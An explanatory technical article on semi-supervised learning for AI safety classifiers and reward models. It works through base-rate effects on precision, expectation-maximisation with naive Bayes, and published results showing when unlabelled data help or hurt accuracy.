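# Semi-supervised learning for safety classifiers and reward models with few human labels

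## Safety classifiers, reward models and the shortage of human labels

Semi-supervised learning methods train a model on a small set of examples that people have labelled, the labelled seed, together with a much larger set without human labels, the unlabelled pool. In AI safety, these methods are particularly useful for safety classifiers and reward models. A safety classifier scores a prompt or a response for harmfulness under a written policy. A reward model learns from comparisons of responses to score how good a response is. Both learn from human judgements. A developer with a new policy or domain usually has too few of these judgements, but any working service accumulates unlabelled text in its logs.

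The running example is a developer who runs a chat service and has just added a rule to its policy. People have labelled 200 prompts under the rule, 100 as harmful and 100 as harmless. These are the seed. The pool is 100,000 prompts from the service's logs. About 1,000 of them are harmful, but the developer does not know which. The base rate, which is the share of examples that are harmful, is 50% in the seed and 1% in the pool. This difference causes considerable problems.

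### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier takes a prompt, a response or both and outputs a score between 0 and 1, which developers usually read as the probability that the text breaks the policy. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) treat classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks, because a chatbot can give a harmful answer to a harmless question.

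Many classifiers are language models. Meta's Llama Guard generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (the unit of text that a language model produces at each step). *TWGuard* (2026), a study of classifiers for local linguistic settings, uses the probability of that token as the score. A probe needs much less compute. It is a small model that takes as input the internal activations of the language model it monitors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

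The developer sets a decision threshold, written τ, and the system flags every text whose score exceeds it. A lower threshold flags more harmful text but also more harmless text.

### Measuring a classifier

Every verdict falls under one of four counts. With "harmful" as the positive class, which is the convention in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) and most work on the subject, a true positive (TP) is a harmful text that the classifier flags and a false positive (FP) is a harmless text that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a harmful text that gets through, and a true negative (TN) a harmless text that gets through. The usual metrics follow from these counts:

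- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged texts that are in fact harmful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when precision and recall are both high.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all texts.

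A classifier that flags only the few most blatant cases will score well on precision even though it misses the rest, so *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, advises reading precision together with recall.

The base rate matters just as much. Suppose the developer's classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows its results on a balanced test set of 200 fresh prompts and on the whole pool.

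| | Balanced test set | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful / harmless prompts | 100 / 100 | 1,000 / 99,000 |
| True positives | 90 | 900 |
| False positives | 5 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but on the pool more than five of every six flags are false alarms, because 5% of 99,000 is far more than 90% of 1,000. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.9%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate on the pool, which is higher than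 the accuracy of the one in the table.

*TWGuard* measures the false-positive rate, among other metrics, because its developers had seen false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs in deployment.

Many safety classifiers use a default threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that this is often a poor choice. For two fine-tuned classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. Tuning the threshold by either measure uses up labelled examples, and a developer with 200 has few to spare. Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall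 curve (AUPRC), which summarises performance over all thresholds.

A threshold can also stop working under distribution shift, when the examples a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues found, for example, that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

### What a reward model does

People find it hard to score hundreds of responses out of ten consistently, and easier to say which of two responses is better. The training data for a reward model therefore consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one.

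To turn such choices into scores, the most common method uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each response a number r, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that response a is preferred. If response a scores 1 point higher, the probability is about 0.73, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

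Training adjusts the model so that the human choices become probable. If a is the response that the annotator preferred, the loss for the pair is

loss = −log P(a preferred to b) = log(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

and training minimises the average over all pairs. With a lead of 2 points for the preferred response the loss is about 0.13. If the annotator in fact chose the other response, the loss is about 2.13, and that pair pulls on the model some seven times as hard. A wrong label on a pair that the model already ranks correctly is thus a costly mistake.

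Some reward models compare two responses directly instead of scoring each separately. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, use a preference model of this kind, which takes both responses at once and predicts "A" or "B". They shuffle the order of the responses in the training data because models tend to favour one position. The usual test for both designs is the share of held-out pairs on which the model picks the response that the benchmark marks as better, where guessing gives 50%.

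Developers use a reward model's scores to train language models in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In rejection sampling, the language model writes several responses to a prompt and the developers fine-tune it on the best-scoring ones. The reward model can also label new pairs of responses for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs. In every case, errors in the reward model pass into the language model.

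### Why human labels are scarce

The hardest cause to fix is that violations are rare. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that safety classifiers are traditionally trained on thousands of safe and unsafe examples that people curate under a fixed policy, and must be retrained when the policy changes. For a week-old rule, those thousands of examples do not exist, and reading random traffic is a slow way to find them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported that 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. At those rates, an annotator would have to read about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 cases of self-harm, and almost 600,000 to find 100 of threatening hate. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed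 possible signs of psychosis or mania. The running example has a much higher rate, 1%, so finding 100 harmful prompts takes only about 10,000 random readings.

Developers can use active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which examples to label. Markov and colleagues sent annotators a mixture of random prompts, prompts that the classifier scored highly and prompts that it scored near 0.5. They found up to 22 times as many undesired examples as with random sampling alone. But active learning requires a working classifier to begin with, and it tends to find violations like those the classifier already recognises.

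Some domains need experts to label the data. For its work on mental-health conversations, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, and the psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed over 1,800 model responses. This was a large effort by medical standards, but it produced a small dataset for machine learning. The experts agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

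Annotators disagree more about culturally grounded content than about generic topics, as they did in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, where four people labelled each culturally grounded prompt and response. Some judged criticism of the Thai royal family safe, for instance, and others judged it unsafe. Items without a clear majority get a third label, "sensitive". Clearer instructions reduce disagreement, as Markov and colleagues found when they held regular sessions with annotators over borderline cases, but they do not eliminate it. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, study the resulting trade-off between the number of items and the number of raters for each. With 1,000 judgements, a developer can get single labels for 1,000 prompts or five labels each for 200, so more reliable labels mean a smaller seed set.

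Adding more raters per prompt reduces random error but not systematic error. Random error is unrelated to the content of the example, so a majority vote or a larger sample averages much of it out. Systematic error recurs on the same kind of example, such as when annotators all miss a coded slur, and more labels from the same people will not remove it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that annotators' mistakes can be correlated in this way.

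Evaluating model outputs is also cognitively and sometimes emotionally demanding, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists among the things that make good oversight harder. Boredom can make labels less reliable. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), who worked on offensive pairings of search queries and advertisements at Google, report that raters struggled to stay focused and consistent when almost all the examples were inoffensive. The noisy labels then limited how well their first classifier could perform. Larger models did not help, and often became more confident in wrong predictions.

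Reward models have a somewhat different bottleneck, which is the human time needed to judge comparisons in every domain where people will use the model. Pairs to compare are never rare, because a language model can write two responses to any prompt in seconds. "Few labels" is also relative in this literature. He et al. count 43,750 labelled pairs as a small seed, since their full dataset has about 700,000.

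### Where further supervision can come from

If people cannot label the pool, developers have three other main sources of labels, and each fails in a different way.

One source of labels for the unlabelled pool is the model's own predictions. The developer trains a model on the labelled seed, applies it to the pool and trains again on the results. Expectation-maximisation uses the predicted probabilities, and self-training uses pseudo-labels, usually only the confident ones. No person or other model checks these predictions, so an error the model learned from the seed can end up in its training data.

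Another source of labels is a separate AI model, the labeller, whose labels are used to train a student. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a large Gemini model on human labels and used it to label examples for a small student that was fast enough to serve live traffic. A labeller can add knowledge that the seed lacks, but it can also add its own systematic errors, and its behaviour can change with an update. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) therefore calls for continued checks against human judgement. The main reasons to train a student, rather than have the labeller apply the policy itself, are cost and speed. OpenAI says that its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which take a written policy as input, are hard to run over all the content on a platform, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still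 outperform them.

Developers can also create synthetic examples by choosing a label first and having a language model write a text to fit it. This is attractive when the pool contains almost no violations. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write self-harm examples for the first version of their classifier. In a later test, they added 69,000 curated synthetic examples built from templates, and AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. But performance fell when they added uncurated synthetic data twice the size of their labelled set. They suspected that noise in the synthetic data was the cause, since they already had a large set of good labels by then. A synthetic text may not match its intended label, and even a correctly labelled one may look little like what users type.

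### The seed-only baseline

In AI safety, the problem predates chatbots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considered a cleaning robot whose real goal is a result that its user would approve after hours of inspection, which is too long to spend on every training run. The paper described the task as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward but observes the reward on only a small fraction of its attempts. It proposed several remedies, including a model that predicts the missing rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) summed up the problem as training an agent with sparse human feedback.

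The 2016 paper also named the result to beat, which is the agent's performance when it learns from the labelled attempts alone. For classifiers and reward models, the equivalent is the seed-only baseline, a model trained only on the labelled seed. Any gain from the unlabelled pool must be measured against this baseline, with the same starting model and the same test set. For example, if a classifier trained on 200 labels and the pool reaches an F1 of 0.78, and the 200 labels alone give 0.75, the pool has added only 0.03.

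Dinută and colleagues trained a 180-million-parameter language model on 200 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. Its F1 on the WildGuard test set was 0.748, averaged over three random draws of the 200 prompts. With labels for all of the roughly 77,000 training prompts, the same model reached 0.870. Training on unlabelled prompts as well as the 200 labelled ones therefore had a gap of about 0.12 to close. With 2,000 labels and no unlabelled prompts, the model scored 0.828, which left a gap of about 0.04. A developer who can afford the extra 1,800 labels has less to gain from unlabelled prompts, and a method that does well with 200 labels may add little with 2,000.

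## Expectation-maximisation on labelled and unlabelled text

Statisticians were combining labelled and unlabelled data to build classifiers in the late 1960s. In 1977 Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin set out the general theory of expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure for fitting a model when some of the data is missing. Here the missing data are the labels of the unlabelled texts. EM alternates between estimating those labels as probabilities and refitting the classifier using them.

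Unlabelled text can help a classifier because it shows which words occur together. *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, by Nigam, McCallum and colleagues, gives the example of a classifier that has learned from its few labels that "homework" indicates the target class. Unlabelled documents containing "homework" often contain "lecture" too, so the classifier can learn to recognise a document that contains "lecture" but not "homework", even though no labelled example mentioned lectures. A moderation classifier could learn a new slang term for a drug in the same way.

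### A naive Bayes text classifier

Naive Bayes is the simplest classifier to combine with EM. It crudely assumes that each document is generated by first drawing a class, such as harmful or harmless, and then drawing every word independently from that class's word distribution. The model ignores word order. Each word distribution is a component of the model, and the basic version has exactly one component per class.

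Training on labelled documents only requires counting. For a word w, a class c and a vocabulary of V words:

P(w | c) = (1 + occurrences of w in class c) / (V + occurrences of all words in class c)

P(c) = (1 + documents in class c) / (number of classes + number of documents)

The added 1s keep a word that never occurred in a class from getting a probability of zero. To classify a document d, the model multiplies the probabilities of its words to get P(d | c) and applies Bayes' rule:

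P(c | d) = P(c) × P(d | c) / Σ P(k) × P(d | k), where the sum runs over all classes k.

EM adds the pool in four steps:

1. Fit the classifier on the seed alone.
2. E-step: compute P(c | d) for every document in the pool.
3. M-step: refit the classifier on the seed and the pool together, counting each pool document as a fraction of a document in each class. A document with a 0.7 probability of being harmful adds 0.7 of its words to the harmful counts and 0.3 to the harmless counts.
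4. Repeat the E-step and the M-step until the classifier stops changing.

The labels of the seed stay fixed throughout. In the experiments of Nigam and colleagues, about ten rounds were usually enough.

These steps increase the probability of the model given all the data. In logarithms, with θ standing for all the word and class probabilities and y for the label of a seed document, the quantity is

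l(θ) = log P(θ) + Σ<sub>seed</sub> log [P(y) × P(d | y)] + Σ<sub>pool</sub> log [Σ P(c) × P(d | c)]

The first term is the prior, which corresponds to the added 1s in the counting formulas. The second measures how well the model accounts for the labelled documents and their labels. The third does the same for the unlabelled documents, summing over every class a document might belong to because its class is unknown. Because this sum is inside a logarithm, counting can't give a direct solution. EM makes counting possible again by using the E-step's probabilities in place of the missing labels. Dempster, Laird and Rubin proved that a round of EM never lowers l, but EM can still stop at a local maximum, where small changes lower l although a better solution exists elsewhere.

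The objective l does not measure the classifier's accuracy on new documents. EM makes the model more probable, which improves accuracy only if more probable models are also more accurate.

### One round by hand

Suppose that the developer's new rule forbids help with hacking and that the vocabulary contains only "exploit" and "server". The seed has one harmful prompt, "exploit exploit", and one harmless prompt, "server server". From these the classifier estimates:

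- P(exploit | harmful) = (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.75, and P(server | harmful) = 0.25
- P(exploit | harmless) = (1 + 0) / (2 + 2) = 0.25, and P(server | harmless) = 0.75
- P(harmful) = (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.5

The pool has three prompts, A, B and C. Prompt B reads "exploit server server". For the harmful class the product is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.0234, and for the harmless class it is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.0703. The probability that B is harmful is therefore 0.0234 / (0.0234 + 0.0703) = 0.25. The E-step repeats this calculation for A and C.

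| Pool prompt | "exploit" | "server" | P(harmful) | Added to harmful counts | Added to harmless counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.80 exploit | 0.20 exploit |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 exploit, 0.50 server | 0.75 exploit, 1.50 server |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 server | 1.80 server |

In the M-step, the harmful class now has 2 + 1.80 + 0.25 = 4.05 occurrences of "exploit" and 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 of "server". The harmless class has 0.95 of "exploit" and 5.30 of "server". The new estimates are:

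- P(exploit | harmful) = (1 + 4.05) / (2 + 4.75) = 0.748
- P(exploit | harmless) = (1 + 0.95) / (2 + 6.25) = 0.236
- P(harmful) = (1 + 1 + 0.90 + 0.25 + 0.10) / (2 + 5) = 0.464

Leaving out constants, l rises from −11.96 to −11.94. In the next E-step the probability that B is harmful drops from 0.25 to 0.23.

The round also changed the classifier's estimate of the base rate from 0.5 to 0.464. With the developer's 200 labels and 100,000 pool prompts, the pool supplies 99.8% of the documents in the M-step, so the estimated base rate and word probabilities depend almost entirely on the classifier's own guesses about the pool.

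### How self-training differs

Self-training replaces the probabilities with hard labels. In the example, it would label A harmful and B and C harmless, and count every word in full. P(exploit | harmful) would then be (1 + 4) / (2 + 4) = 0.833, compared with 0.748 under EM, because self-training treats a 90% probability as a certainty. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, it would keep A and C and discard B. Self-training works with any classifier that outputs a label, including a fine-tuned language model, whereas EM in this form needs a model of how the text is generated.

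In practice the difference can be small with naive Bayes. Under the first set of estimates, each extra "exploit" in a prompt triples the odds that it is harmful, so a prompt that contains "exploit" ten more times than "server" would have odds of 59,049 to 1. Words in real text aren't independent evidence, so the classifier becomes far too confident. Nigam and colleagues suspect that this overconfidence caused an odd result in their experiments, where adding a small pool to a small seed lowered accuracy and a larger pool raised it again.

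In *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views*, Ng and Cardie found that self-training and a version of EM that also selects features both did better than co-training on a language-processing task. In co-training, two classifiers that see different features of each example label data for each other.

### Large gains with few labels

EM has done well at sorting messages from Usenet, an early network of internet discussion groups. In *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*, Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell trained a naive Bayes classifier to tell which of 20 groups a message came from, using a collection of about 20,000 messages spread evenly over the groups. With 300 labelled messages, 15 per group, the classifier was 52% accurate when trained on those alone and 66% accurate when EM added 10,000 unlabelled messages. With one label per group, EM raised accuracy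 from 20% to 35%, and with 5,500 labels it raised accuracy only from 76% to 78%. To reach 70% accuracy, naive Bayes needed 2,000 labels on its own and 600 with EM.

The model behind these gains makes plainly false assumptions about how people write. It still worked on this collection because more probable models were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between model probability and test accuracy across the runs.

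The journal paper by Nigam and colleagues also traces how the classifier changed during one run on web pages from university computer science departments. The task was to tell course pages from student, faculty and project pages, with one labelled page of each kind. The labelled course page described an artificial intelligence course at Dartmouth, so at first the words that best predicted a course page included "intelligence", "artificial" and "dartmouth". After two rounds over 2,500 unlabelled pages, they included "lecture", "due", "homework" and "assignment". Accuracy in this run rose from 50% to 71%.

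The advantage disappeared as the seed grew. With four labelled pages, EM raised average accuracy on the web pages from 40% to 55%, but with 240 it lowered accuracy from 81% to 79%. The unlabelled pages made up 91% of the documents in the M-step and outweighed labels that were already good enough. Nigam and colleagues therefore multiplied the pool's counts by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen by cross-validation on labelled documents. With 240 labels, the chosen factor reduced the pool to 5% of the total weight and raised EM's accuracy from 79% to 82%, which was not a statistically significant gain over the seed-only baseline of 81%. In the running example, a 5% share would make the pool of 100,000 prompts count for about as much as ten labelled ones.

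### Part-of-speech tagging

Researchers had met the same problem earlier in part-of-speech tagging, where a program marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Their taggers were hidden Markov models, which have one set of probabilities for which tag follows the preceding tags and another for which words go with each tag. The version of EM for these models is the Baum-Welch algorithm.

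*Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model* (Merialdo, 1994) used about a million words of Associated Press news, all tagged by hand. Merialdo trained taggers on different numbers of tagged sentences, then ran EM on the words of all 40,186 training sentences, without their tags. The table gives the share of words tagged correctly in 2,000 test sentences.

| Hand-tagged sentences | Before EM | Best EM round | After ten rounds |
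|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform start) | 77.0% | 86.6% (round 10) | 86.6% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 93.1% (round 3) | 92.6% |
| 2,000 | 95.4% | 95.8% (round 1) | 94.4% |
| 5,000 | 96.2% | 96.3% (round 1) | 94.8% |
| 20,000 | 96.9% | 96.7% (round 1) | 95.2% |
| All 40,186 | 97.0% | 96.8% (round 1) | 95.2% |

In Merialdo's tagging experiments, a model trained on only 100 tagged sentences, each with more than 20 words to tag, reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for ten rounds of EM on a million untagged words. Adding EM to the 100-sentence model raised accuracy by about three points before it began to fall. With the full tagged set, ten rounds of EM increased the number of wrongly tagged test words from 1,365 to 2,183. EM always improves the model's fit to the words, but as Merialdo points out, a better fit can go with worse tagging. He recommended tagging as much text by hand as possible, checking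 each round of EM against held-out tagged text, and stopping as soon as accuracy falls.

He also tried fixing the tag probabilities for the 1,000 most frequent words at their values from the hand-tagged text and letting EM change only the rest. Accuracy still fell, from 97.0% to 96.1% after ten rounds, compared with 95.2% without this constraint.

Even the uniform start relied on human labels. Merialdo gave all his taggers a dictionary of the tags each word could take, built from the entire hand-tagged text, including the test sentences. Almost half of the words had only one possible tag, so choosing at random among the permitted tags was already right 77.0% of the time. The comparison between 100 sentences and EM is still fair because both used the dictionary. However, a developer with only 100 tagged sentences would not have had that dictionary.

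In *Part of Speech Tagging in Context*, Banko and Moore found that accuracy depended heavily on the dictionary. They rebuilt Merialdo's tagger for the Penn Treebank, a different collection of hand-tagged English, and trained it on untagged sentences with a dictionary that listed every tag an annotator had ever given each word. Its accuracy was 71.9%. When they removed the tags that were rare for a given word, many of which came from annotation errors and odd conventions, accuracy rose to 93.9%. They needed the hand-tagged text to know which tags were rare.

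Elworthy (1994), in *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, asked when EM would improve a tagger and when it would damage it. He trained taggers on hand-tagged text, deliberately degraded parts of some of them, and ran ten rounds of EM on text that was the same as the training text, similar to it or clearly different. Across 24 runs he found three patterns:

- Classical: accuracy shows a rising trend over the rounds. All 12 runs in which he had replaced each word's tag probabilities with the overall tag frequencies followed this pattern.
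- Early maximum: accuracy rises for two to four rounds and then falls. This happened in nine runs. The word probabilities were good in all of them, but either the tagger had no information about which tags follow each other or the new text came from another source.
- Initial maximum: accuracy is highest in the first round and falls from then on. This happened in three runs, all with an undamaged tagger on the same or similar text.

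The quality of the starting model and its match to the new text therefore predict how accuracy changes during EM. Elworthy's explanation is that EM moves every starting model towards a similar quality, so a poor tagger improves and a good one deteriorates. He advised skipping EM if the training text and the new text are nearly identical, running a few rounds if a good tagger must handle different text, and running it until it converges only if there is neither tagged text nor a good dictionary. He looked for a statistic that could detect a fall in accuracy without labels, but neither perplexity, a standard measure of fit, nor the average probability of the tagger's choices tracked accuracy closely.

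In *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, Johnson (2007) gave a reason for the poor results. He trained taggers from random starts with no dictionary, then matched the groups of words that EM had formed to real tags, with at most one group per tag. EM made the groups roughly equal in size, whereas in real text six tags cover more than 55% of the words. With 50 groups, 40% of the words ended up with the right tag. This rose to 46% when Johnson allowed only 25 groups, and to 47% when he added a prior that favours unequal groups. He also ran EM for much longer than Merialdo or Elworthy, and found that accuracy often fell after the first few rounds but started to recover after about a hundred. Ten rounds may therefore be too few to show where EM would have ended up, although it is unclear whether a tagger that starts from good labels would also recover.

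A tendency towards groups of equal size is a problem for a safety classifier, because its two classes differ in size far more than the parts of speech do.

### Reuters news and the varied negative class

In the experiments so far, EM lost accuracy mainly when there were plenty of labels. On Reuters news stories, it lost accuracy with only 50 labels. A Reuters story can have several topics, so Nigam and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of the ten most common ones. Each classifier had 10 labelled stories on its topic, 40 labelled stories on other topics, and 7,000 unlabelled stories. The table gives test accuracy. "EM, one component" is the basic method, and the last two columns show a fix that gives the negative class several components.

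| Topic | Seed-only | EM, one component | EM, best number of components | EM, number chosen by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acq | 86.9% | 81.3% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| corn | 94.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| crude | 94.3% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| earn | 94.9% | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| grain | 94.1% | 93.6% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| interest | 91.8% | 87.6% | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| money-fx | 93.0% | 90.4% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
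| ship | 94.9% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| trade | 91.8% | 90.2% | 95.0% | 90.7% |
| wheat | 94.0% | 94.5% | 97.8% | 96.3% |

Basic EM lowered accuracy for seven of the ten topics, most of all for "acq", the stories about company acquisitions. The algorithm worked as intended and found a more probable model for every topic. But for "acq", accuracy fell as model probability rose, with a correlation of −0.99 between the two.

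The cause was the negative class, "not about acquisitions", which covers up to 89 other topics, from wheat harvests to interest rates. The model had a single word distribution for all of them, so it could fit the pool better if the component meant for acquisitions also covered some of the negative stories. When Nigam and colleagues inspected the most probable solutions, one component held most of the negative stories, and the other held most of the acquisition stories and a considerably larger number of negative ones. The two components no longer corresponded to the two classes, a failure that theory predicts for incorrect models more generally.

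The fix is to give the negative class several components, each covering a cluster of related topics. Human labels don't include a negative story's component, so EM estimates it for the labelled stories as well as for the unlabelled ones. A labelled negative story has zero probability of belonging to the positive component, and the E-step divides its probability among the negative components. To classify a new story, the model adds up the probabilities of all the negative components. With ten negative components, the correlation for "acq" changed from −0.99 to 0.55. With the best number of components for each topic, EM beat the seed-only baseline on all ten topics.

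Part of that improvement came from giving naive Bayes several negative components rather than from the pool. With training on the labelled stories alone, this change raised the result for "wheat" from 94.0% to 96.2%, and adding the pool raised it to 97.8%. Compared with this stronger seed-only baseline, EM did better on eight topics and slightly worse on "earn" and "ship".

A developer also could not have known the best number of components, because Nigam and colleagues found it using the test labels. When they chose it by cross-validation on the seed, four topics ("corn", "money-fx", "ship" and "trade") fell below the seed-only baseline. With 50 labelled stories, each story accounts for two percentage points of measured accuracy. The seed-only baseline and the best version of EM for "corn" were only 2.6 points apart, so the choice could depend on one or two stories. Cross-validation consistently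 chose too few components, such as 3 for "corn" where 40 worked best. Nigam and colleagues suspect that a shortcut contributed to this. To save computing time, they ran EM once with all the labels and then subtracted the word counts of the held-out story, so some of its influence remained.

Accuracy is also a weak measure for rare topics, and in their journal paper Nigam and colleagues score the same experiments by the breakeven point, the value at which precision and recall are equal when the decision threshold is adjusted. By this measure basic EM hurt six topics instead of seven. For "ship" the breakeven point fell from 44.3% to 34.1%, although accuracy had dropped by only 0.8 points. For "acq" it rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.7%, even though accuracy had dropped by 5.6 points. EM had therefore not made the classifier worse at ranking acquisition stories above the others. Much of the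 lost accuracy probably came from a threshold of 0.5 that no longer suited the model, but choosing a better threshold also requires labels.

### Why moderation data resemble Reuters

The Usenet collection had 20 classes of equal size, each on a different subject. A safety classifier, like a classifier for a single Reuters topic, has one narrow class and another that contains everything else. Nigam and colleagues give the example of a program that monitors a network administrator's email for the rare emergency worth paging her about on holiday. The other emails include personal messages, routine requests and spam, so a single word distribution describes them badly.

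In the developer's pool, the harmless class contains recipes, homework, translations, travel plans and code. Suppose that 10,000 of its 99,000 prompts are ordinary programming questions, which share a distinctive vocabulary and outnumber the harmful prompts ten to one. With only two components, the model will probably fit the pool best if one of them covers programming. The labelled hacking prompts start the harmful component close to that vocabulary, so it is more likely than the harmless one to drift there. If it ended up covering all the programming questions and all 1,000 harmful prompts, only 9% of its flags would be correct, even though each round of EM had raised l.

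The developer's data are harder than the Reuters data because the share of positive examples differs more between the seed and the pool. Nigam and colleagues used seeds with 20% positive examples for topics that made up between 1% and 30% of the stories, while the developer's seed is 50% harmful and the pool 1%. Chat logs also cover more subjects than a newswire, so the harmless class may need many more than ten components. A broad policy can also require several components for the harmful class.

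The developer must use the 200 labels to choose settings for both repairs, the extra components and the lower weight for the pool. The seed contains 100 harmless prompts, so the smallest nonzero false-positive rate that can be measured on it is 1%. This is above the maximum of about 0.9% needed for 50% precision on the pool at 90% recall.

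## Why unlabelled data can raise the error rate

On the Reuters stories, EM found a more probable model for every topic, but for most topics that model classified less accurately. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, explained how this can happen and showed that unlabelled data can increase a classifier's error even where more labelled data would reduce it.

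### The theorem

The theorem concerns models of how examples and their classes arise together, such as naive Bayes, when maximum likelihood sets the parameters θ. Let C be the class of an example and X its features, for instance its word counts. People have labelled a share λ of the examples. As the number of examples grows and λ stays fixed, the estimate of θ tends to the value that maximises

λ E[log p(C, X | θ)] + (1 − λ) E[log p(X | θ)]

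Here p is the probability under the model, and E is an average over the true distribution of the data. One term covers the labelled examples and the other the unlabelled ones, as in the objective l that EM increases. In the running example λ is 0.002, so the unlabelled term has almost all the weight.

Suppose first that the model is correct, meaning that some value of θ reproduces the true distribution exactly. That value maximises both terms, so the limit is the same for every λ. Adding the pool then reduces variance, the part of the error that comes from the chance selection of training examples, and brings the classifier closer to the best possible one than the seed alone would.

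If the model is wrong, no value of θ reproduces the true distribution, and different values of θ usually maximise the two terms. The estimate is a compromise between these values, and a large unlabelled pool moves it towards the one that maximises the second term. That term doesn't depend on class labels, so the value that maximises it can give a poor classifier. The resulting error is bias, so collecting more data does not remove it, and a larger unlabelled pool can increase it by making λ smaller.

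### A Gaussian example

Cozman and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two classes and two Gaussian features, x and y. In one class the true correlation between the features is 4/5, but the model assumes it is zero. The calculation below keeps that mistake and otherwise uses values chosen for easy arithmetic.

Class A has its mean at x = 0, y = 1.5 and a correlation of 4/5. Class B has its mean at x = 1.5, y = 0 and no correlation. Every variance is 1, and each class makes up half of the data. The model has the right means and variances, so it only has to estimate η, the share of class A. It assigns an example to A when

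y − x > −(2/3) log(η / (1 − η))

| Source of the threshold | Estimated share of A | Threshold on y − x | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited labelled data | 0.50 | 0 | 7.7% |
| Unlimited unlabelled data | 0.57 | −0.18 | 9.0% |
| Best possible threshold | – | 0.35 | 6.5% |

The correlation keeps the differences y − x in class A close to 1.5. Under the model, they would vary much more, and some members of A would have differences near or below zero, where the model would give them a low probability of belonging to A. Very few members have such differences, so the average probability of A over the data is above 0.5, and EM raises η to match. This moves the threshold further into class B. With λ at 0.002, the result would be almost the same as with no labels.

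Labelled data alone don't lead to the best threshold either, because the model is wrong with or without the unlabelled pool. In another example, the pool could have moved the threshold towards the best one. Maximising the likelihood doesn't make a move in either direction more likely.

Unlabelled data can improve even a wrong model when labels are very scarce. Cozman and colleagues also tested Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Adding unlabelled records lowered the error rate with 30 labels and raised it with more. This is probably because an estimate from 30 labels is so unstable that the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. With more labels, there is less variance to remove, but the bias remains. EM showed the same pattern on university web pages and in part-of-speech tagging.

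### Self-training and safer estimates

Replacing probabilities with hard labels does not avoid the problem. *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2015) points out that self-training effectively optimises the same objective as EM, and that both can get much worse as the unlabelled pool grows if the model's assumptions are wrong. Classifiers trained only on labelled data tolerate wrong assumptions much better, and usually still improve with more labels.

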